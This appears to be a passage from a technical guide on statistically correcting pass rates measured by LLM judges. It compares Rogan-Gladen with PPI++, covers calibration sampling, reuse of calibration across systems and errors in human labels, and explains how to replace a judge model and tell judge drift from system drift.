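PPI++ is more precise than Rogan-Gladen because it also uses the share of the 200 responses that the experts passed, whereas Rogan-Gladen uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. The human pass rate and the Rogan-Gladen estimate are nearly independent measurements of the same quantity, each with a margin of about 7 points. Their best weighted average has a margin of 4.8 points, the same as PPI++.

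*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this ordering holds generally for pass/fail labels in large samples. PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance that any standard method can. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were only 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

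### How much labelling a judge saves

In the example, adding 1,000 judge labels with a Rogan-Gladen correction gives a slightly less precise estimate than using the 200 human labels alone. PPI++ gives a more precise estimate, equivalent to using about 400 human labels without a judge. But even with unlimited judge labels, the 200 human labels would give only as much precision as about 490 human labels alone.

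The saving depends heavily on the judge. The next table keeps the true pass rate at 60%, with 200 human labels and 1,000 judge labels:

| Sensitivity / specificity | J | Rogan-Gladen margin | PPI++ margin | Human labels alone for the PPI++ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.92 | ±4.4 | ±3.7 | about 680 |
| 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.75 | ±6.9 | ±4.8 | about 400 |
| 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.50 | ±12.1 | ±5.9 | about 260 |
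| 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.25 | ±25.4 | ±6.6 | about 210 |

Lee and colleagues worked out when a Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even in the most favourable case of a 50% pass rate. If both are 0.90, the correction helps only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

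*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on multiple-choice questions. Eight models judged each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of judge and tested model. A Rogan-Gladen correction would have needed fewer human labels than a simple human check in only six of those pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as doing without it. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, which makes high agreement easy to reach.

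For the six useful pairs, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. The section on adjudication estimates that an adjudicated label costs about $50, so at that price the judge would have saved money for all six. For the other 50 pairs, it would not have saved money however much a human label cost.

These results somewhat understate how useful judges are in general. The judges in the study by Choi and colleagues had no reference answer, so they had to solve each question themselves. Both papers also compare human labels with Rogan-Gladen, the less precise method. But PPI++ doesn't always save labels in practice either. Chen and colleagues applied it to three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes, using a tenth of the votes as human labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and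 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. By the standard formula, intervals from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had values of J between 0.14 and 0.46, too low to make up for the noise that PPI++ adds in such a small sample.

### Which responses to label

For a Rogan-Gladen correction, evaluators can choose how many true passes and true fails to include in the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the margin is smallest at about this ratio:

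fails / passes = (1 / reported rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

In the example, the ratio of fails to passes is 0.54 × 2, or about 1.08, so the 200 labels should cover about 104 fails and 96 passes. They suggest starting with a pilot of 10 of each to estimate the error rates, then choosing the rest.

Here the margin falls only from 6.9 to 6.7 points, because a random draw is already close to the best mix. A system with few bad responses needs few labels on them, since an error in the specificity estimate then has little effect on its pass rate. The only difference between the best mix and a random draw is that the best mix has more of the kind of response the judge gets wrong more often.

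Evaluators also don't know which responses are bad until experts label them. If 40% are bad, experts would have to read about 260 responses to find 104 bad ones. Using all 260 labels is better than discarding the surplus passes, and it brings the margin down to 6.3 points.

The judge's verdicts, in contrast, are available in advance. One option, described in the section on adjudication, is to check a random 100 of the judge's passes and a random 100 of its fails. If those 200 come from the 1,000 judged responses, the margin is 5.2 points. Checking 130 passes and 70 fails, in proportion to the judge's own verdicts, lowers the margin to 4.9 points, the same as PPI++ gives with a random 200 of the 1,000.

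Sampling answers by the tested model's stated confidence can also improve precision, without a judge. Choi and colleagues had each model state its confidence in every answer, then sampled from each confidence level in proportion to the number of answers in it. This works even if the model is badly overconfident, as long as it is right more often when its stated confidence is higher. With 200 labels on GPT-5.5's answers, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each level raised the error to 4.6 points because few answers had low confidence.

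### What has to stay constant

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its wider margin because it allows the calibration sample and the test to have different pass rates. Suppose the evaluator calibrates on an old version of a system with a true pass rate of 60%, and a new version's true rate is 40%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.95 and 0.80, so it passes 50% of the new responses. With the old calibration sample, the methods give:

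| Method | Estimate for the new version (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 40% |
| PPI | 45% |
| PPI++ | 50% |

PPI subtracts the 5 points by which the judge overstated the old version's rate, but the judge overstates the new version's rate by 10 points. PPI++ starts from the old version's 60% and moves only part of the way down. Simulations by Lee and colleagues show the same pattern.

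The Rogan-Gladen correction fails if the judge's error rates change after calibration. Suppose the new version's bad responses are more persuasive, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.65. The judge now passes 59% of the responses, and correcting this with the old error rates gives 52%, which is still 12 points too high.

Much of the disagreement over methods disappears once the evaluator decides which responses the experts will label. If they label a random sample from the system being scored, as Chen and colleagues assume, PPI++ is the better choice, and changes in the pass rate or the judge's error rates since an earlier test don't matter. Rogan-Gladen is useful when nobody can label the new system's responses, but it requires assuming that the judge's error rates are the same as in the earlier test.

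Studies often don't test whether a judge's error rates in the calibration sample also apply to the data being corrected. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. A calibration sample of 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97, which the study used to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared items from two human reviewers, but the calibration sample had no such pairs. The paper says it is plausible but untested that the error rates also apply to them.

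A judge's error rates can also change when the mix of responses changes, even if the judge treats each kind of response as before. If specificity is 0.90 on short responses and 0.60 on long ones, average specificity will be lower for a system that writes more long responses. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long responses separately, then combining the results. Evaluators can use the method in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) to model the gap between a judge's scores and human ones as a function of features such as length or sentiment, and test whether each feature makes a difference. If length does, evaluators should not reuse the calibration sample for a system whose responses are much longer.

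### One calibration sample for two systems

Reusing a calibration sample is most tempting when comparing a new system with one that already has labels. Fiedler tested this on the MMLU-Pro questions described earlier, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the existing system and Gemma 3 12B as the new one, using a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. One version of the Rogan-Gladen correction estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's calibration labels alone and applied them to both models.

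In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points better on the test questions. The table shows its estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
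| PPI++, same number of labels as Qwen only | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

With shared calibration, Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen became a deficit of 22 to 33 points, and the intervals excluded any lead at all. Mistral Large, for example, had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.40 on Qwen's answers, so J was about 0.38. It passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers, which the formula converts to about 24%, although the true rate was 76.6%. It passed 82.6% of Qwen's, which the formula converts to 58%, compared with a true rate of 71.8%.

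The raw labels already had the two models in the wrong order, and a shared correction could not have fixed that. Sharing one J simply inverts the earlier formula for the gap between two systems:

corrected gap = reported gap / J

Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign. It can only enlarge the gap, in this case by a factor of 2.6.

Fiedler also derives how far off the challenger's rate will be in large samples:

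error = [true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / J

Each difference is the judge's value on the challenger minus its value on the existing system, and J is the value for the existing system. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.24 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and its specificity was 0.05 lower. The formula gives an error of about −46 points, which is most of the actual 52-point error.

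Calibrating Rogan-Gladen on each model separately removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma 3's lead by 9 to 10 points. Fiedler used a single random split, so an unlucky draw of calibration questions probably explains much of that error. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the true pass rate in the calibration sample, and the judge's labels do little to correct a bad draw.

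#### Checking whether the error rates match

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and the difference between the two values, with intervals. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. The interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13, which excludes zero and is clear evidence that J differed between the systems.

Shared calibration can give the wrong gap between models even when a judge passes this check. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points. Shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both estimates excluded zero.

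A check on a few hundred labels can easily miss a harmful difference in the judge's accuracy between systems. For the judge from the first example, with 120 passes and 80 fails labeled for each of two systems, the margin of error on the difference in J is about 0.14. A difference of 0.10 in specificity alone would usually go unnoticed, yet it would create a false gap of about 5 points between two equally good systems. The check also needs labels from both systems, which removes most of the saving from sharing. Evaluators who have those labels should use them to correct each system's pass rate separately.

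#### Labelling the comparison directly

Correcting two rates separately can leave too much uncertainty about a small difference between them. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked models about invented cities, films and scientists, then compared a neutral follow-up prompt to reconsider with a pressure prompt insisting that the thing existed. According to an automatic scorer, the rate of unsupported claims was 11.3 points higher after the pressure prompt. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections, each based on 48 reference labels, reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

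Labelling 300 matched pairs of responses directly gave a gap of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The interval was narrower, as expected, because this took 600 reference labels instead of 96. The reference labels also came from another language model, so the study didn't measure how far the scorer was from human judgement. But it shows that 48 labels per condition are far too few to correct a gap of this size, and that matching the cases is a good way to use a larger number of labels.

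### When the judge is too weak to correct

A low J makes Rogan-Gladen unstable because the formula divides by it. Gemma 3 answered 33% of Fiedler's law questions correctly, and Mistral Large judged its answers with a J of 0.14. Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Gemma 3's own answers, estimated the pass rate at 2%, with an interval from 0% to 38%. PPI++ with the same labels estimated 37%, with an interval from 32% to 42%. The PPI++ estimate is usable, but the 367 calibration labels alone would have given about the same margin, so the judge added almost no precision.

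The formula can also return an impossible, negative pass rate when the judge's reported rate is lower than its estimated rate of false passes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study kept the raw rates as its main result. Setting a negative rate to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does, is harmless when the estimate is only slightly negative and the interval accurately reflects the uncertainty. A clearly negative rate means that the error rates are wrong or come from too few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the most likely values within set limits. This can rule out absurd results but can't make up for missing labels.

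These limits are reasonable for an ordinary pass rate:

| J on the system being scored | What to do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is acceptable if fresh labels are impossible and there is good reason to think the error rates carry over. |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Use PPI++ with fresh labels. Rogan-Gladen is usually less precise than the human labels alone. |
| Below 0.5 | Report the human pass rate, and improve the judge before using it again. |
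| Interval includes zero | Don't correct. The judge may be no better than guessing. |

The lower limit of 0.5 matches the one in the test plan for judges. PPI++ still works below 0.5, but the judge saves so few labels there that the extra assumptions and code are seldom worth it.

### How many human labels to collect

The number of labels depends on the margin the evaluator needs. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and a true pass rate of 60%, the requirements are:

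| 95% margin | Human labels alone | PPI++ with 5,000 judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | about 370 | about 160 |
| ±3 points | about 1,020 | about 470 |
| ±2 points | about 2,300 | about 1,200 |

At $50 a label and a margin of 3 points, the judge saves roughly $28,000, which is a good reason to use one even though experts still have to label 470 responses. A pilot of about 100 labels is enough for a first estimate of J, which the evaluator can use to recalculate the table. If that estimate is 0.3, there is little point in running the judge on the other 5,000 responses.

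Comparing two systems takes more human labels than measuring one. If each system's pass rate has a margin of error of 4.8 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 6.8. Narrowing that to 3 points would take about 1,050 human labels and 5,000 judge labels per system. Fewer human labels are usually needed if experts label both systems' answers to the same tasks, but the calculation must then keep each pair of answers together. Fiedler does this with a bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. It redraws the calibration and test questions separately so that the interval reflects the uncertainty from both.

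The Rogan-Gladen correction can be unreliable if the human-labeled sample has few true passes or few true fails. In the first example, a 10-point error moves the corrected rate by about 5 points if it is in specificity and by 8 if it is in sensitivity. With only 20 true fails, the margin on a specificity of 0.80 is almost 18 points. A random sample of 200 contains about 20 fails if the system's true pass rate is 90%. An error in specificity then has little effect on that system's corrected rate, but the sample provides little information about how the judge would do on a worse system.

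### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods estimate the share of responses that the adjudicators would pass, so any leniency in the human labels carries over to the corrected rate. Choi and colleagues show that the same formula applies to people as to a judge. Suppose adjudicators wrongly fail 2% of good responses and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones. If a system's true pass rate is 60%, they will pass 0.98 × 60% + 0.10 × 40%, or about 63%, of its responses.

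If evaluators know the adjudicators' error rates, they can correct the human pass rate the same way they correct a judge's. They can estimate those error rates from planted errors or from a subset of responses that a larger panel has examined more carefully. These estimates have their own margin of error, which more ordinary labels don't reduce. If adjudicators miss five of 50 planted errors, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. When the true pass rate is near 60%, that range alone makes the corrected pass rate uncertain by about 7 points.

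Mistakes that people and the judge share are harder to correct. Suppose 400 of 1,000 responses are bad, the adjudicators miss the errors in 40 of them, and the judge passes those 40 and another 40. Measured against the adjudicators' labels, the judge's specificity is 0.89, but its true specificity is 0.80. The correction then gives a pass rate of 64% instead of 60%, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. Labellers can also come to share the judge's mistakes when they see its verdict before deciding, as they did in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*.

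If the adjudicators could not decide some responses, the evaluator can run the correction twice, counting those responses first as fails and then as passes. If six of the 200 responses in the PPI++ example are undecided and the experts pass 117 of the rest, the estimate is 58.5% in the first run and 61.5% in the second. Including the sampling margin at both ends gives a range of about 54% to 66%. Further sampling would narrow the margin, but the 3-point gap between the estimates would remain until someone settled how the rubric applies to the undecided responses.

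## How to replace a judge model without breaking comparisons

A judge's measured sensitivity and specificity apply only to the configuration that was tested, so evaluators who replace the model have to measure them again. Until they do, pass rates from before and after the change are not comparable, even if the new judge is more accurate than the old one.

### How a better system can get a lower score

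In earlier examples, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 reported a pass rate of 65% for a system whose true rate was 60%. Suppose the evaluators switch to a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Its Youden's J is higher (0.85 against 0.75), and it labels 92% of this system's responses correctly, up from 89%. But it is also stricter, so it reports a pass rate of only 56%. The developer then releases a better system:

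| | True rate | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| New system | 66% | 69.5% | 61% |

The new system would score higher than the old one under either judge. But if the developer compares its 61% with the 65% published for the old system, it will seem 4 points worse, because changing the judge lowered the figure by 9 points and improving the system raised it by only 5.

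The gap between these two judges is 15 points minus a tenth of the true pass rate, so it is 12 points for a system at 30% and 6 points for one at 90%. The old judge passes more bad responses, which inflates weak systems' pass rates the most. Subtracting 9 points from every old result would therefore not make the old and new results comparable.

### Why judges change

A provider can point an alias to a new model at any time, and the evaluator may not be able to tell from the output. The providers in *BenGER* returned no snapshot identifier for the judges' aliases, so the benchmark could record only the model name and the date of each run. Dated snapshots are safer, but providers eventually withdraw them.

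Evaluators also change judges on purpose, usually because a newer model is cheaper or more capable. Sometimes two groups choose different judges for the same benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench, while Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the UK AISI's evaluation software, still used the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini by default in early 2026. Its maintainers called that model outdated but kept it because three judges they tried showed no statistically significant difference in agreement with physicians. But judges with similar agreement can produce very different pass rates, as earlier sections showed.

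The two versions give these scores, as percentages of the available points:

| Tested model | OpenAI | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 46.6 |
| o3 | 60 | 50.5 |

The weakest model gained and the strongest lost, which is what a judge with a lower J would produce. The differences are larger on the hard subset, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2 in OpenAI's results and 20.5 in Inspect Evals' results. Someone who tested a new model with the default settings and compared its score with the published 2 could report a large but false improvement.

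The judge may not be the only cause. Inspect Evals generated new responses, and for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o it used only 250 conversations, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. It also had to test a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had withdrawn the March 2025 version. Without the original responses, nobody can separate the effects of these changes.

### Three ways a new version can differ

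*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) is the most detailed test of what happens when a newer version of a model replaces an older one as judge. It used 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which human reviewers had rated soundness and identified weaknesses. Old and new versions of three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep, judged the same proposals with the same prompt. The study made 14,882 judge calls, including some later tests on commercial models.

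Of the proposals, 48 served as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The rest formed a pool for checking whether the anchors were representative. In the table, shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the judges' scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, also in SD. Rank agreement is 1 if both versions put the pool in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

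| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank agreement | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

As a judge, Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5 to weak, middling and strong proposals alike. It also separated sound from flawed proposals better. With a fixed pass mark, switching to Qwen 3.6 would raise the pass rate even though the proposals were the same. An evaluator could correct much of this increase by choosing a new pass mark.

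The ranking also changed somewhat, but much of that change was noise. When Zhang and Yang ran the same Qwen version twice, 24% to 29% of the top 30% changed, compared with 37% between versions.

**The order changes.** The average shift from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 on the pool was small enough to be chance, but it combined large shifts in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest-rated third. No single new pass mark can correct for both shifts. On a benchmark, a change like this would lower the scores of weak systems and raise those of strong ones.

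Switching to Gemma 4 may be an improvement, since it agreed best with the reviewers' soundness ratings of the six judges, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. But the best available judge can also be the one whose results are hardest to compare with earlier ones.

**The scores no longer distinguish most proposals.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. A pass mark at or below that score would pass at least 93% of the proposals, and one just above it would pass at most 7%. The judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read a few of them would probably have noticed nothing wrong. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, so the failure was in turning its assessment into a number.

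Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores. The same model did not have this problem on 48 pieces of code, although it was 0.79 SD more lenient than the old version. The fault therefore depended on the prompt and the kind of text as well as the model. The old version was also an unreliable judge of proposals. Its two runs had a rank agreement of only 0.34, which accounts for part of the 59% turnover.

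New versions might score differently because they know more about the research. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 SD or more. Irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much. Adding background information to the prompt is not a reliable way to make two judges agree, although expert notes might help more than the basic facts used here, which a model had extracted.

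### A test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

From these results, Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls on anchors before a new judge goes into use:

| Finding on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|
| More than half the scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Do not use the new judge |
| The two versions agree on the order less than each agrees with itself | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
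| More than 10% of decisions at the pass mark change | Recalibrate the scores |

The next test applied the method to two dated snapshots of commercial models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter and separated sound from flawed proposals almost as well as GPT-5.4. At a pass mark of 6, switching to GPT-5.5 changed 12.5% of the pass/fail decisions. The paper's conclusion was that the new judge was healthy but needed recalibration.

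On 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 SD and 33% of the decisions changed. The anchors had shown the correct direction of the shift but greatly understated the problem. Half of them were clearly sound or clearly flawed, and such cases seldom score near the pass mark. Recalibrating with the anchors reduced the changed decisions to 19%, which is still a lot for anyone comparing individual labels.

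The check is also less settled than the table suggests. The thresholds were set after much of the open-weight data had been collected. Taken literally, the rule on order would require rescoring for Qwen and for the GPT pair, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as shifts of scale. Rank agreement on the anchors was 0.85 between the two GPT versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 when each version scored them twice. This matters little if a benchmark's responses have been kept, because rescoring is the better choice either way.

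Nearly all of the evidence concerns research proposals, with only a small test on code. The judges also gave scores, not pass/fail labels, so the effect on a pass rate depends on the pass mark. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations could change many labels if most responses score close to that mark, but hardly any if most score well above or below it.

### Newer judges are not always stricter

It would be convenient if newer judges were always harsher, since evaluators could then expect a drop and allow for it. The known cases don't support this:

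| Change of judge | Material | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Proposals | More lenient |
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Code | No clear shift |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | Proposals | Depends on quality |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Proposals | Stricter |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | Proposals | More lenient |
| GPT-5-mini → GPT-5.4-mini | German legal exams | Much stricter |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → 3.5 Flash | Chat answers and summaries | Slightly more lenient |

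The first five rows come from Zhang and Yang, the sixth from *BenGER* and the last from Li's *Who Drifted* (2026). They are a small convenience sample, so they can't show which direction is more common. They do show that the model's name and release date are not enough to predict it, and the Qwen rows show that a result on one kind of text may not apply to another.

Yang, Hou and Yang found few detectable differences in accuracy between neighbouring releases, but equally accurate judges can still report different pass rates.

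### When the conclusions survive

*BenGER* replaced its main judge, GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5.4-mini between its first and final versions and rescored every response. The conclusions about tiers of models held, with the closed flagship models still ahead of the open-weight models. On the largest set of exam cases, their average lead grew from about 9 points to 16 on the 100-point scale.

The pass rates changed drastically, though. A solution passes with 50 points, and these are the results on the same set:

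| Tested system | GPT-5-mini as judge | GPT-5.4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 6% |
| Llama 4 | 76% | 5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B had the same pass rate with the first judge but were 77 points apart with the second. The first version also counted some superseded responses, but removing them raises average scores by at most about 3 points, so almost all of the drop in scores must come from the change of judge.

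The new judge was probably better. On 15 model-written solutions that people had also graded, its grades differed from the mean human grade by 13 points on average, compared with 23 for the old judge. The new judge's correlation with the human grades was slightly lower (0.64 against 0.68), so an evaluator looking only at correlation would have had no reason to switch.

*BenGER* also had six judges score the same solutions. All six ranked the systems similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.92 with the main judge, but the overall pass rate ranged from 58% to 88%. Subtracting each judge's average offset from the human grades narrowed the range to 46%–62%, but it also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro from the second most lenient judge (74%) to the strictest (46%). An offset based on 15 solutions is too uncertain for this correction, and a constant offset may be wrong near the pass mark even when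 it is right on average.

A finding that one tier of models is clearly better than another can still hold after a change of judge, but evaluators can't carry over a system's exact pass rate, such as 94% of its exams, or a ranking of systems with similar scores.

### The changeover

Long before replacing a judge, evaluators need to start storing every response, the judge's full output and the whole judge configuration, including any snapshot identifier. They also need an anchor set with adjudicated labels, which should include about 100 true passes and 100 true fails from several systems, with enough borderline cases to resemble the benchmark. Evaluators must not use the anchors as worked examples in the judge's prompt or when editing that prompt.

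While both judges are available, evaluators score the anchors twice with each to measure how many verdicts change by chance. They should keep the prompt and settings the same where possible, but a new model may not accept the old settings. Zhang and Yang had to run both GPT models on OpenAI's default sampling settings because its interface rejected the ones they had used for their other judges.

The next step is to compare each judge with the adjudicated labels. In this example, the anchor set has 120 true passes and 80 true fails, and the two judges are those from the start of the section:

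| Change from old to new judge | True passes | True fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to fail | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Fail to pass | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The new judge passes 18 fewer responses, which lowers the pass rate by 9 points, from 65% to 56%. Both judges labelled the same responses, so the margin of error on that difference is only about 5 points, and the new judge is clearly stricter.

It is less certain whether the new judge is more accurate. Of the 28 changed verdicts, 17 are corrections and 11 are new errors, a split that would often happen by chance between two equally accurate judges. Two hundred anchors are enough to show that a switch will move the pass rate, but often too few to prove that the new judge is more accurate. If cost is the reason for switching, the new judge only needs to be accurate enough.

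#### Reject, rescore or calibrate

The new judge should be **rejected** if its J is below 0.5, the minimum in the earlier test plan, or if it gives nearly every response the same verdict. Rewording the prompt may help, as it partly did with Mistral Small 3.2, but it creates a new configuration that must go through the same tests. The old judge can stay in use in the meantime.

**Rescoring** every system's stored responses is the right option if the new judge is acceptable. In the opening example, this gives the old system 56% and the new one 61%, so the improvement is visible again. Rescoring is usually cheap. Li puts one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.00156 for a short item, which comes to about $16 for ten systems with 1,000 responses each. Even if long responses cost twenty times as much, rescoring would cost far less than 200 adjudicated labels, which cost about $10,000.

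Rescoring puts all systems on the same scale, but it doesn't remove the new judge's bias. If evaluators have adjudicated labels for each system, they can correct the new pass rates with the methods from the previous section. The corrected rates should stay at about 60% for the old system and 66% for the new one, whichever judge they use.

Evaluators should **calibrate** by choosing a new pass mark if the judge gives scores and only the scale has moved. They should choose the pass mark that best fits the adjudicated labels, because matching the old judge's decisions would carry over its errors. They should then check it on responses that were not used to choose it. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones on 24 anchors, and it failed on other proposals for both Qwen and Gemma. With 40 proposals drawn at random from the pool, a typical fit removed about three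 quarters of Qwen's average shift, but even 80 were not enough for Gemma.

For pass/fail labels, calibration means using both judges' error rates to convert an old pass rate to its equivalent under the new judge. Correcting the old judge's 65% for its errors gives 60%, as in the previous section, which corresponds to 56% under the new judge. With 1,000 responses and these 200 anchors, the margin of error on the converted figure is about 6 points, too wide to confirm a 5-point improvement. The conversion assumes that each judge's error rates are the same on the old system's responses as on the anchors. It is a last resort for old results whose responses no longer exist.

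### When the old judge is gone

A provider may withdraw a judge before anyone has compared it with its successor. How much evaluators can recover depends on what they saved.

A team that can no longer run the old judge loses almost nothing if it saved that judge's verdicts on the anchor set. It can run the new judge on the same anchors and compare the two sets of verdicts. To tell a real change from noise, it also needs saved repeat runs from the old judge, since it can't produce new ones.

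Evaluators who have the old systems' responses but no anchor set can rescore those responses with the new judge and compare all systems on the new scale. To learn how wrong the old published rates were, they can have experts adjudicate a random sample of those responses and compare the experts' labels with the old judge's saved verdicts.

If only the published pass rate is still available, evaluators have no sound way to link it to new results. If they can still run the old system, they can generate new responses, but these may differ from the original ones. Otherwise, they have to report the old pass rate as a separate series.

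An open-weight judge avoids the worst of this problem, because evaluators can keep the exact weights for as long as they have the hardware to run them. A benchmark can also use one fixed open-weight model as a second judge for every system. If the main judge's results suddenly change and the second judge's don't, that is a sign that the main judge has changed. The second judge needs adjudicated labels as well.

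### Telling judge drift from system drift

Monitoring a deployed system is harder because both the system and the judge can change without notice. When the average score falls, the company has to decide whether to withdraw a product update or investigate the judge.

Li proposes mixing human-labelled anchors into the stream of new responses. In the main set-up, the judge rescores one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. The anchors never change, so a change in the system being evaluated can't affect their scores. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

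It is hard to decide when a shift in scores is large enough to matter. A common approach is to run an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores after every new item. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows over hundreds of tests. In Li's simulations, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

The alternative is a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, at each anchor, bets that the judge's scores have moved away from the original ones. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li ran ten of these tests at once, one for each direction of change on five scoring criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10% however often anyone looked. In practice it was about 3%.

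A second test of the same kind watches the system's scores for a drop. The rule for combining them is:

- If only the test on the system raises an alarm, the system has changed.
- If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the system alarm, the judge has changed.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the system's scores, and the alarm for the system may go off first. Li tested this by switching to a stricter scoring prompt partway through simulated streams of chat answers. The method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 29 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 10 with a waiting period of 300. On summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, it made no such errors with the 300-item wait.

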